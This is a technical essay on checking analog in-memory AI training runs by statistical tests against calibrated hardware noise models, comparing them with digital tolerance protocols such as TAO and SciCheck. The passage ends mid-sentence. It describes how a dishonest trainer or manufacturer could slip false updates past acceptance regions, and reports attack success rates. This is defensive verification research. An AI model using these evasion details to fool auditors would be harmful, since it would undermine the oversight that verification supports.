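# Verifying analog AI training with statistical tests against hardware noise models

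## How analog training works and why rerunning it gives a different result

Analog in-memory computing runs neural networks on chips whose memory also does the arithmetic. A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. An ordinary processor has to fetch the weights from memory each time it multiplies by them, which takes a lot of time and energy. An analog chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a microscopic device and multiplies in place by sending current through the device. But physical quantities fluctuate, so the same chip produces slightly different numbers when it repeats the same work.

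Engineers can tolerate the fluctuation, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to verify how a model was trained. The usual check is to rerun part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights, which on analog hardware it practically never does. One proposed substitute is a statistical test. The verifier would calibrate a simulator of the chip against measurements of real devices, use it to work out which results honest training could plausibly have produced, and check whether the trainer's result is among them.

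### The tile

The basic unit of an analog chip is the tile: one crossbar array of memory devices together with its converters. Wires run across the array in rows and columns, and a device sits at every crossing. Suppose two devices on one column have conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens (µS), and their rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts. By Ohm's law the devices pass 4 and 5 microamperes. By Kirchhoff's law the two currents add on the shared column wire, which carries 9. The column has multiplied two pairs of numbers and summed the results, with no processor involved. In general the current on column $i$ is

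$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij} V_j,$$

where $G_{ij}$ is a conductance and $V_j$ the voltage on row $j$. That is one entry of the product of a matrix and a vector, the operation that dominates neural-network computing, and all columns produce their entries at once. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, take an array of 512 by 512 devices as an example, which makes 262,144 multiplications in a single step. Conductances cannot be negative and weights can, so designers usually give each weight two devices and use the difference, $w = s(G^+ - G^-)$, with $s$ a scale factor.

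The rest of the computer is digital, so the array needs converters for its inputs and outputs. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage or a pulse of a certain length, and an analog-to-digital converter turns each column's current back into a number. Both clip values outside a limited range and round values within it to a limited number of steps; Le Gallo and colleagues give 254 steps as a typical setting. A trainer can log the digital numbers exactly, but the conductances can only be measured indirectly, because every reading passes through the array's noisy currents and then through a converter that rounds.

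Several kinds of device can serve as the memory. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. A filamentary memristor (resistive memory, or ReRAM) has a thin conducting thread that grows or dissolves inside an insulator. Electrochemical memory moves ions in and out of a channel. In all of them, a short voltage pulse raises or lowers the conductance slightly, which makes training on the chip possible.

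### One training step

Training repeats three operations many times over. In the forward pass the tile multiplies an input by the weights, digital or analog circuits apply a simple non-linear function, and the result goes on to the next layer. At the last layer a comparison with the right answer yields an error. In the backward pass the controller feeds the error into the columns and reads the rows, so that the same array multiplies by the transposed matrix and each layer receives its share of the blame. Then comes the update. Each weight should change by

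$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i\, \delta_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the input on that weight's row, $\delta_j$ the error on its column and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of the steps.

It is hard to do this for every device at once. Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed sending random pulses along the rows and columns. The density of pulses on each row follows $x_i$, and the density on each column follows $\delta_j$. One pulse supplies half the voltage needed to change a device's conductance, so the conductance changes only where a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. The probability of a coincidence is the product of the two densities, so the number of coincidences estimates $x_i\delta_j$.

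This estimate is rough. With trains of ten slots and a pulse probability of 0.5 on the row and 0.4 on the column, the expected number of coincidences is two, but about 11% of cases have none and about 12% have four or more. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the train's length. Even so, in Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, a network reading handwritten digits learned as well with ten slots as with exact arithmetic. A trainer can control this source of randomness by recording the seed of the pulse generator, or by using the deterministic pulse trains that Le Gallo and colleagues list as an alternative. But no seed controls how far each device moves when the pulses arrive.

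Other schemes rely more on digital circuits. In the Tiki-Taka family of algorithms, a second analog array accumulates the gradient (the set of desired changes) and transfers it to the weights from time to time. In mixed-precision training, a digital processor computes the gradient and adds it to a buffer, and the controller fires pulses only when the buffer holds at least one pulse's worth. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. If one pulse nominally moves a weight by 0.001 and the buffer holds 0.0034, the controller fires three pulses and keeps 0.0004 for later. It subtracts the nominal 0.003 regardless of what the device did, because it never reads the weight back. The log of such a run would record the exact number of pulses sent to each device but not the resulting weight. Any difference between the nominal and actual change affects training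 only through the next forward pass, which uses the actual conductances.

A controller can pulse a device, measure its conductance, and pulse again until the conductance is close to its target. This "program-and-verify" loop takes time and energy and wears the devices out, so much of the research on analog training tries to avoid it.

### Where the randomness comes from

Device-to-device variation is the set of fixed differences between devices that are meant to be identical. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, applied 5,000 identical weak pulses to each of 1,268 filamentary memristors. Most lost conductance nearly linearly, but a minority did not, and some showed no downward trend at all. A verifier with access to the chip could in principle map these differences device by device, because they don't change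 between training runs.

Cycle-to-cycle variation means that one device responds differently to the same pulse at different times. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) shows this in measured curves from 1,189 phase-change devices and the 1,268 memristors. The changes in conductance are random, and their typical size depends on the device's current conductance. A chance difference early in training therefore alters the response to later pulses.

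Read noise is a fluctuation in the measurement, so two readings differ even when the conductance stays roughly the same. Drift is slow movement of the conductance itself after the last pulse. Renaudineau and colleagues set 3,456 devices to values between 16 and 100 µS and left them on the shelf. After 8 days, 94.1% had moved by less than 3 µS, and after 90 days, 90.7% had. That is excellent stability for a classifier but poor for someone hoping to find the same weights three months later, since 3 µS is about 3.6% of the whole range and nearly one device in ten had moved further.

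The sizes of these effects vary widely with the technology. For a ruthenium-based molecular memristor, *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) gives a cycle-to-cycle spread of 31.9 nanosiemens (nS), or 8.9%, a device-to-device mismatch of 107.2 nS, and read noise between 27.2 and 80.5 nS, depending on the conductance. Over most of the read-noise range, a single reading adds more error than a single write, so a verifier would have to average many readings to find out what one pulse did.

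Manufacturers are also under little pressure to eliminate the noise, because a chip can be good enough to train on even if its results are far from repeatable. In their simulations, Gokmen and Vlasov let the size of a step vary from pulse to pulse with a standard deviation of 150% of its mean, or from device to device with a standard deviation of 110%, and the digit-reading network lost no more than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The network could not tolerate a consistent bias, so upward and downward steps had to match to within 5%. A bias accumulates over thousands of updates, while random errors partly cancel.

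### Checking a run by repeating it

Re-execution means checking a computation by running it again from the same inputs and comparing the results. Parties ranging from small firms to governments might want to do this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a client who pays a service to train a model and fears that the service cut the training short or planted a backdoor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers states that have agreed on rules for large-scale AI but do not trust one another. One check it outlines is to test whether a declared piece of training is reproducible, using computers that both sides have secured.

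In the version that Srivastava and colleagues built, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, at regular intervals. The trainer computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the checkpoint changes, and combines the hashes by further hashing into a tree with one value at its root. The trainer then hands over the model's design, the training settings and the random seeds. The verifier, whom the paper calls an auditor, repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the roots match, the check is over. If they differ, the two parties descend the trees, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier matches and the later does not. This takes about ten comparisons for a run with a thousand checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then rerun the one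 disputed segment.

All of this assumes that two honest runs give identical bits. Different models of graphics processor round differently, which breaks this assumption, and Srivastava and colleagues restore it by having the trainer log rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. Such a log cannot help with an analog chip, because the differences arise in the material of the devices.

Rerunning analog training gives different weights even if the verifier uses the trainer's own chip and has the checkpoint, the data and every seed. The verifier first has to program the old weights back into the array, which is inexact. When Renaudineau and colleagues wrote a trained network into their memristors with a program-and-verify procedure, its accuracy was 90.07%, against 89.71% for the same weights in software. The copy happened to be slightly more accurate, but it was not the same network. During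 the forward pass, read noise pushes some outputs across a converter's rounding boundary, which slightly changes the errors computed from them. In that team's training rule, a device receives a pulse only if its gradient exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change near the threshold adds or removes an entire pulse. Even the pulses that match the first run change the weights by different amounts. The second update therefore starts from different weights, as does every later one.

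The chip has also changed since the first run. In an endurance test on four devices, Renaudineau and colleagues found that the same train of pulses produced a larger drop in conductance after repeated cycles of use, an effect they call "wake-up". A device's supposedly fixed characteristics therefore depend somewhat on its history.

Two honest runs are very unlikely to match exactly. Even if each of 8,064 devices had a 99.9% chance of giving the same digital reading after both runs, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agreed would be $0.999^{8064}$, or about 3 in 10,000. With 205,000 devices it would be about $10^{-89}$, so a verifier who required matching hashes would reject almost every honest trainer.

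How far apart honest runs end up is less well documented. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a small single-layer classifier five times to tell four species of bear apart, with both the multiplications and the updates done on the chip. The final accuracies ranged from 65.3% to 76.7%. Five two-layer networks, for which software did the multiplications from measured conductances, had a much narrower range, from 87.9% to 91.2%. These figures are at best suggestive of how far device noise drives runs apart, because the paper does not state whether the five runs shared a chip and does not separate device noise from other differences between runs, such as the order of the training data. Networks with similar accuracies can also have different weights.

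The training rule also matters, because each pulse adds a new random error, so a rule that needs fewer pulses gives two reruns fewer chances to diverge. In simulations that replayed measured device behaviour, a learning rule from Dupuis and colleagues reached about the same accuracy on photographs of house numbers with 6.4 pulses per phase-change device as standard backpropagation did with 378.

### How far analog training has come

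Nobody yet trains a frontier model this way. Wu and colleagues compiled a table of analog training studies in which every learned matrix of the network sits on analog arrays. The largest run on physical hardware in the table, published by Ambrogio and colleagues in 2018, trained about 205,000 analog weights on small colour images. Progress on this measure has been slow, with hardware runs of 165,000 weights in 2015 and 199,000 in 2020. Even these experiments may rely on an outside computer for the gradients, the scheduling or the control of the pulses.

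Renaudineau and colleagues reported a later hardware result in January 2026, but it was no larger. Their work used at most 8,064 devices, two per weight, and trained only the final layers of a classifier whose earlier layers ran in software.

Simulations have trained much larger models. Wu and colleagues simulated training a language model with 123.5 million analog weights, about 600 times the hardware record, on 2.4 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They used IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit (AIHWKit), with device models calibrated to measurements of electrochemical memory. The simulated analog models did worse than digital ones at every size, but improved with size at nearly the same rate. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, fell as $N^{-0.231}$, compared with $N^{-0.238}$ for digital training, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The main experiments used a single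 random seed each, so the results don't show how much one such run differs from the next, which a statistical verifier would need to know.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, roughly 850,000 times as many as the largest analog network trained on hardware. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) treats training many kinds of model on analog hardware as an open problem. For frontier AI, verifying analog training is therefore a question about future systems, since there is no analog training run of that size to inspect. The chips that might support one are still being designed, so their designers could include whatever a verifier turns out to need, such as a log of the pulses or access to repeated readings of the weights.

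## What the verifier tests: the claimed update and the range of acceptable results

Honest analog training has many possible results, so the verifier needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. The rule applies to a claimed update, which is the trainer's statement that a particular set of starting weights, data and settings produced a particular set of new weights. The settings include the learning rate, the training method, the random seeds and the type of chip. One claimed update may cover a single training step or several hundred.

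The verifier feeds the declared inputs into a noise model, the equations and fitted parameters that give the probability of each result the hardware could produce. Write $W_0$ for the starting weights, $d$ for the data, $s$ for the settings and $W_1$ for the new weights. The null hypothesis, meaning the assumption that the verifier keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough, is

$$H_0:\quad W_1 \sim P(\,\cdot \mid W_0, d, s).$$

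In words, the new weights are a random draw from the distribution that the noise model gives for the declared start, data and settings. Before looking at $W_1$, the verifier chooses an acceptance region $A$, the set of results to treat as consistent with an honest update, so that

$$P(W_1 \in A \mid W_0, d, s) = 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, the probability of rejecting an honest update. A verifier who sets it at 1% and checks 1,000 honest updates will reject about ten of them, so a long run needs a much smaller $\alpha$ per update.

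The equation fixes the probability of the region but not its shape. For one weight with a bell-shaped distribution, the region could be the middle 99% of results, or everything except a thin slice around the centre. A sensible choice depends on which false claims the verifier most wants to catch, and the null hypothesis does not describe those.

The test also checks only the result, so a trainer who drew $W_1$ from the same simulator using the declared inputs, without ever using an analog chip, would pass as often as an honest one.

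No published scheme appears to apply such a test to analog training. The closest precedent, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues), is for digital training. It proposes that the verifier repeat selected steps and accept weights within a fixed distance of the recomputed ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing that distance optimally requires a precise model of the noise. Candidate noise models already exist for analog hardware because engineers build them to predict how accurate a network will be.

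### Four premises

A passed test supports the trainer's claim only if four premises hold. First, the distribution of honest updates is known, which depends on how well the fitted noise models match real devices. Second, the verifier can see enough of the update to compare it with that distribution. Third, false claims fall outside the acceptance region often enough for the verifier to catch them, which leaves open how small a falsehood the test can detect. Fourth, someone trustworthy vouches for the noise model, though it is unclear who could.

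Any one of them can fail while the others hold. A verifier with a perfect noise model but very noisy readings has to accept almost any result. Good readings don't help much if the chip's manufacturer, wanting its customers to pass, supplies a noise model with twice the real spread, which doubles the width of the acceptable ranges.

### Three kinds of test

Suppose ten devices each receive 100 upward pulses. In AIHWKit's default settings, weights range from about −0.6 to 0.6, one pulse moves a weight by 0.001 on average, and cycle-to-cycle variation has a standard deviation of 30% of that step. Assume for now that all ten devices have the average step and that the verifier can read them perfectly. The predicted change is then 0.100 for each device, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.0003 = 0.003$.

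In the simplest test, the verifier computes a tolerance interval for each weight and accepts the update if every weight falls inside its interval. For a false alarm rate of 1% over ten independent weights, each interval must contain 99.9% of honest results, which gives 0.100 ± 0.0099. The intervals widen as the number of weights grows, and for 10,000 weights they extend 4.9 standard deviations to either side.

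Now let the trainer report these ten changes:

0.104, 0.103, 0.105, 0.102, 0.104, 0.103, 0.106, 0.103, 0.104, 0.105

All ten changes lie well inside the range from 0.090 to 0.110, so the update passes. But they are all higher than claimed, by 0.0039 on average, which could happen if the trainer used a learning rate about 4% larger than declared. If the trainer had used the declared rate, the chance of all ten devices moving by 0.102 or more would be about one in a million.

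A goodness-of-fit test catches this because it considers all the residuals together. A residual is the difference between the reported and predicted change, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the null hypothesis is true, the residuals in this example follow a standard bell curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, across all possible values, between the actual and predicted shares of residuals below that value. Here the gap is 0.75, since the model puts 75% of honest changes below 0.102 and the trainer reported none there. With ten weights, the test rejects at the 1% level if the gap is above 0.49. Jia and colleagues use the same test on the starting weights of a digital run, to stop a trainer from passing off partly trained weights as a random start. Fewer than ten gradient updates were enough to make such weights fail at the 1% level.

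Goodness-of-fit tests differ in what they detect. Another common test adds up the squared residuals. The ten changes above give a total of 18.3, which honest updates exceed about 5% of the time, so this test would accept them at the 1% level. A trainer who skipped the hardware and reported exactly 0.100 ten times would get a total of zero. Updates on real devices vary, so the verifier also has to reject totals that are too small.

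A single weight hardly affects a test of the whole collection of residuals. On a tile of 262,144 devices, a trainer could change one weight enormously and shift the distribution of residuals by less than four parts in a million. A tolerance interval would expose that change, so a careful verifier would run both tests and divide the false alarm rate between them.

Both calculations require a formula for the distribution of each residual and assume that the residuals are independent. Real devices may satisfy neither condition. Dupuis and colleagues measured devices with heavy-tailed programming steps, meaning that extreme jumps occur more often than under a bell curve.

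The verifier can avoid the formulas by comparing the claim with draws from the simulator. The verifier simulates the update, say, 999 times from the declared inputs, computes one summary number for each simulated update and for the claimed one, and ranks the 1,000 numbers. If the null hypothesis is true, the claimed update is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The verifier rejects the claim if its number is among the ten most extreme. If the simulator is right, the false alarm rate is exactly 1%, whatever the shape of the noise and however the errors of different weights depend on one another.

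This requires 999 simulated runs, and the errors it can detect depend on the summary number. The average residual would reveal the ten high changes, but it would miss an update in which half the weights were too high and half too low.

### What the verifier can observe

So far the verifier has had perfect readings and known devices. On real hardware, the most direct way to read weights is to apply a full input to one row and nothing to the others, so that each column's output is the weight where it crosses that row. Le Gallo and colleagues give typical simulator settings for the errors in such a reading: a standard deviation of 0.04 for noise on each output, 0.01 for noise on each weight, and a converter that covers the range from −10 to 10 in 254 steps of about 0.079 each. The total change from 100 pulses is barely larger than one converter step, and the change from a single pulse is about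 1/79 of a step.

Taken together, the noise and the rounding give one reading a standard deviation of about 0.047. The verifier needs two readings, $R_0$ before the update and $R_1$ after it, and each has its own error $\varepsilon$:

$$R_1 - R_0 = (W_1 - W_0) + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0.$$

The errors are independent, so their variances add even though the readings are subtracted. If $\sigma_u$ is the spread the devices cause in the update and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of one reading, the observed change has variance $\sigma_u^2 + 2\sigma_r^2$. With $\sigma_u = 0.003$ and $\sigma_r = 0.047$, the standard deviation is 0.067, which is 22 times $\sigma_u$ and two-thirds of the change itself. With this much noise, the verifier can't detect a 4% error in the claimed learning rate unless it pools a great many weights.

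The verifier can reduce read noise by averaging repeated readings. Bringing it down to the level of the device noise would take about 490 readings before the update and 490 after it, or about half a million operations on a tile with 512 rows. Averaging also reduces the rounding error, because the noise pushes successive readings to different sides of a rounding boundary and their average settles close to the true value.

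The verifier can do better by driving all the rows at once with patterns of +1 and −1 and solving for the individual weights. Each output then carries information about 512 weights. With the same settings, about 23 full readings before and after the update would be enough, as long as the summed currents stay within the converter's range.

Averaging readings does not remove an error they all share. Le Gallo and colleagues distinguish fast read noise, which changes with every multiplication, from low-frequency noise, which changes much more slowly. A burst of readings averages out the first but barely reduces the second. AIHWKit can also simulate a kind of write noise in which every weight has two versions. Pulses act on a "hidden persistent weight", while the forward pass uses an apparent weight that differs from it by a random amount, which stays fixed until the next pulse. A thousand readings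 would determine the apparent weight very precisely, but the next update starts from the hidden weight, which would still be uncertain.

A model that predicts a network's accuracy may not be detailed enough for verification. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) used one standard deviation, measured on hardware, for read and write noise combined. That makes sense for someone who only runs a trained network, since both kinds of noise disturb the output. A verifier needs separate figures because averaging repeated reads reduces only the read noise.

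When the verifier checks a chain of updates, neighbouring updates are linked because the reading that ends one also begins the next. If that reading is too high, the first change looks too large and the second too small. When read noise dominates, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is close to −0.5, so a test that treated the updates as independent would have the wrong false alarm rate. A comparison with simulator draws accounts for this correlation if the simulator produces the readings as well as the weights.

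An error in the starting weight changes the predicted update because a device's response depends on its current state. In a common soft-bounds model, each upward pulse has less effect as the weight approaches its maximum. With a maximum of 0.6 and the default step, misreading the starting weight by 0.047 shifts the predicted effect of 100 pulses by about 0.007, more than twice the cycle-to-cycle spread.

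Each device also has its own parameters, which are unknown until someone measures them. AIHWKit draws each device's step size once, when the user creates the simulated tile, with a default spread of 30%. One device might move by 0.0013 per pulse and its neighbour by 0.0007. The prediction for 100 pulses has a standard deviation of 0.003 if the verifier knows the device's step size, and 0.030 if the verifier knows only the type of chip. The null hypothesis can therefore describe either this particular chip or a random chip of the same type. A test against the second is much easier to set up but can miss much larger errors in the claimed update.

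It also makes the errors persistent. A device with large steps has large steps in every update, so checking more updates doesn't average the uncertainty away. The verifier could estimate the step sizes from the trainer's own reported updates, but a dishonest trainer could then influence the calibration.

The verifier can measure a device independently. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* that one can estimate a device's step size, its response at each conductance and its cycle-to-cycle noise from a curve of its conductance after each pulse. Le Gallo and colleagues show such a measurement for a memristor, with 200 pulses up, 200 down, and then 100 alternating pairs. These 600 pulses overwrite the device's stored weight, so the verifier would have to measure the curve before or after the training run.

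Drift acts between the last pulse and the reading. The usual model is a power law,

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu},$$

where $t$ is the time since programming and $\nu$ is the drift exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, a device loses about 18% of its conductance between one minute and one hour. It loses the same share between one second and one minute, so the timing of an early reading matters a great deal. The verifier therefore needs to know when the trainer wrote each weight, or else an error could pass as drift.

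Even if the verifier knows the delay between writing and reading, it can't predict each device's drift exactly, because the exponent varies between devices and with the programmed conductance. Chips often correct for drift by multiplying all the outputs of an array by one factor, which restores the average but leaves these differences in place. AIHWKit doesn't apply this power-law drift during training unless the user calls it explicitly, so a verifier who ran the simulator without that call would wrongly expect no such drift between writing and reading.

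The length of the claimed update is a compromise. The expected change from one pulse is 0.001, much smaller than the reading error of 0.067. Over many pulses in the same direction, the change grows while the reading error stays the same. But a long update contains many forward passes, each with its own noise, and the verifier has to allow for all the ways the run could have diverged during the update.

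### What each training method lets the verifier recompute

The more of an update that analog circuits compute, the more of it the verifier has to test statistically. If the trainer keeps no log, everything after the first analog multiplication is uncertain. If the trainer records the converters' outputs, the verifier can replay the digital part exactly, much as Srivastava and colleagues' verifier copies logged rounding decisions. The verifier still has to check the recorded outputs statistically against the weights, because a trainer could invent them. The table assumes that the trainer logs these outputs and the random seeds.

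| Training method | Analog state | Exact replay | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory gradient descent | Weights | Pulse trains and the number of pulses per device | Multiplications; response to pulses at every step |
| Tiki-Taka | Weights, gradient array and its reference | Pulse trains for both arrays; any digital filter between them | Multiplications; responses on both arrays; readings of the gradient array |
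| Mixed precision | Weights | Gradient, optimizer, buffer and number of pulses | Multiplications; response to the pulses |

In-memory gradient descent relies on Gokmen and Vlasov's coinciding row and column pulses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* that the randomness of the pulses adds zero-mean noise whose variance is proportional to the learning rate times the size of one step.

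A log of the pulses removes the random variation in the number of coincidences from the test. With AIHWKit's default step size, a desired weight change of 0.01 takes ten coincidences on average. If the pulse trains have 31 slots, the number of coincidences has a standard deviation of 2.6, which corresponds to 0.0026 in the weight. At the default noise setting, cycle-to-cycle variation over ten pulses contributes only 0.00095. A verifier who can reconstruct the pulses therefore has to allow for about a third of the spread that a verifier without the log would. The simulator has an optional counter for the pulses that each device receives.

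With Tiki-Taka, the verifier has a second analog array to worry about. Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, describe the method with two equations. For a single weight $w$ and the matching element $p$ of the gradient array, they are

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \beta g_k - \frac{\beta}{\tau}|g_k|\,p_k,$$

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, p_{k+1} - \frac{\eta}{\tau}|p_{k+1}|\,w_k.$$

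Here $g_k$ is the noisy gradient at step $k$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes, and $\tau$ describes the device. The last term in each equation arises because upward and downward pulses have unequal effects away from a device's symmetric point, which the equations place at zero. The change in $w$ depends on $p$, which contains traces of many earlier gradients. A verifier who sees only the weights before and after can't predict even the average change, so the trainer has to declare the state of both arrays.

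The gradient array also needs a reference, the conductance that counts as zero. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* that the second version of Tiki-Taka requires this reference to be nearly perfect. If the reference is off by 0.01, every transfer shifts the weight by $0.01\eta$ in the same direction, so after 100 transfers the error is $\eta$. Independent random errors of the same size would typically add up to only a tenth of that.

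Two newer algorithms correct the remaining offsets with choppers, which reverse signs from time to time so that a constant error largely cancels. The algorithms are meant to make training work on a wider range of materials. They would probably also help a verifier, because the weights would depend less on a quantity that is hard to observe.

Li and colleagues use still more arrays, representing each weight as a sum over several tiles, each counting for less than the one before. This lets devices with few conductance levels together store a precise value. Many combinations of tile states give the same total, so checking only the total doesn't establish the individual states, which affect later updates.

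Mixed precision leaves the least to statistics, because only the multiplications and the devices' responses to pulses are analog. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues used for their simulated language models, the digital buffer $H$ determines the number of pulses for a device:

$$N = \operatorname{trunc}\!\left(\frac{H}{s\,\Delta w_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\Delta w_{\min}$ is the nominal step of the conductance, $s$ converts conductance to weight, and "trunc" drops the fraction. With the recorded converter outputs, the verifier can recompute $N$ for every device. If the log shows three pulses and the recomputation gives four, something in the claim is false, and no noise model is needed to establish it.

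The verifier still has to test whether each device responded plausibly to a known number of pulses. Wu, Xiao and colleagues put the random variation in the response to a single pulse at roughly 5% to 100% of that response, depending on the type of device. If the variations are independent, the total response to 100 pulses would vary by 0.5% to 10%. Mixed-precision training often sends far fewer pulses than that, so the relative spread per device is larger and a heavy-tailed step has less chance to average out.

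The pulse counts also give the verifier a control group. A device whose buffer never reached the threshold received no pulses, so its readings before and after should differ only because of read noise and drift. If they differ by more, either the noise model is wrong about those two effects or someone has changed weights that the declared training would not have changed.

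## Tolerance tests already used on digital hardware

Graphics processors (GPUs) also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and several research teams have built tests that allow for this. Most of these tests check inference (running a finished model) rather than training. They are still the best evidence on how acceptance regions work in practice, because their designers have measured false alarm rates and tried to get false results accepted.

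On a GPU the differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and how it splits them depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the number of requests in the batch.

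The differences are usually small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports them for embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. When the same text went through a GPU in batches of different sizes, the largest change in any number was about $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-4}$ in 16-bit.

### A threshold for every operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets someone who pays a provider to run a publicly known model check the result. The protocol treats the model as a graph of operators, each a single mathematical function such as a matrix multiplication. The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, and each operator has its own thresholds.

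To set the thresholds, the team ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For each operator, they compared the outputs of every pair of GPUs number by number and sorted the differences by size. They recorded the difference at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, kept the largest value seen at each percentile, and tripled it:

$$\tau(p) = 3 \max_{\text{inputs, GPU pairs}} d(p),$$

where $d(p)$ is the $p$-th percentile of the differences. They did this for absolute and relative differences separately. A provider's output passes if its differences from the verifier's own result stay within $\tau(p)$ at every percentile. The 100th percentile works like a tolerance interval, and the lower ones catch small shifts that affect many numbers at once.

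The model's owner commits to the thresholds along with hashes of the weights and the graph, so nobody can change them during a dispute. The provider then runs the model and posts a hash of the result, which anyone can challenge within a set time by rerunning the model. If the two results differ too much, the parties search for the earliest operator whose output breaks its thresholds, using a method like the one Srivastava and colleagues use for checkpoints. They then agree on that operator's inputs and disagree only about its output. The search takes the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as one run of the model.

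There are two ways to settle the dispute over that operator. One relies on IEEE 754, the published standard for computer arithmetic, which limits the rounding error of each basic operation. For 32-bit numbers the limit is a fraction $u = 2^{-24}$ of the result, about 6 parts in 100 million. A computed sum $\hat{s}$ of $n$ numbers $x_i$ can therefore differ from the true sum $s$ by at most

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_i |x_i|.$$

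For 4,096 numbers, this bound allows an error of 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. But the error could be that large only if nearly all the rounding errors had the same sign. If they are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and a bound of about $4u\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 16 times tighter for 4,096 numbers, holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

For the two language models that Yao and colleagues measured, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, real differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the differences and the bounds were both mostly around $10^{-5}$. The other way to settle a dispute is for a committee to rerun the operator and vote using thresholds calibrated to the measured differences. This check is stricter, but it requires an honest majority on the committee and thresholds that everyone trusts.

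The calibrated thresholds raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of each model, though 1,000 runs cannot exclude a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also tried to change the models' answers without exceeding the thresholds, and failed in all 1,250 attempts per model, even with the thresholds loosened threefold. When only the probabilistic rounding bounds applied, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded. With the worst-case bounds, up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large succeeded, which shows that a mathematically sound acceptance region can still be too wide to be of much use.

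These success rates count only changes to the final answer, such as a different label or next word. A provider could still alter the intermediate numbers slightly and pass. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer, but it matters more in training, where the numbers themselves are the product and each step starts from the result of the last. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the protocol to training but did not test this.

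### Tolerances for training steps

*SciCheck* (2026) applies a tolerance directly to trained weights. The trainer commits to a series of checkpoints, and only then does a random draw determine which segments of the run the verifier will repeat. For each segment, the verifier computes

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert},$$

where $w$ is the starting weights, $w'$ the claimed final weights and $\hat{w}$ the final weights from the verifier's own run. The ratio is the size of the disagreement relative to the distance the weights moved. To choose the tolerance, the verifier re-executes segments of a separate training run of its own, takes the largest error among them and adds a margin. The trainer therefore has no influence over the calibration.

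A single tolerance for all steps works poorly when honest errors vary widely in size. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted processor recomputes a GPU's gradients. The two results nearly match on the great majority of steps, but on a few they differ much more even when the GPU is honest. A tolerance set for typical steps makes the verifier reject honest runs, while one large enough for the rare steps lets a dishonest GPU deviate by that much on every step. Earlier schemes for verifying training had a related weakness. Researchers showed that a trainer could forge records that fell within the schemes' tolerances.

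An analog verifier could partly avoid this problem because a noise model predicts a different spread for each device, depending on its conductance and the number of pulses it received. The verifier can then allow a wide tolerance only for devices that the model predicts will be noisy.

### Testing what a language model writes

Language models add another source of variation because they choose each token (a word or part of one) at random according to computed probabilities. Early audits treated the whole output as random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether companies that sell access to a public model run that model or a cheaper variant. A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, without needing a formula for it.

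They collected texts from a trusted copy of the model, whose distribution is $P$, and from the company's service, whose distribution is $Q$. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test estimates

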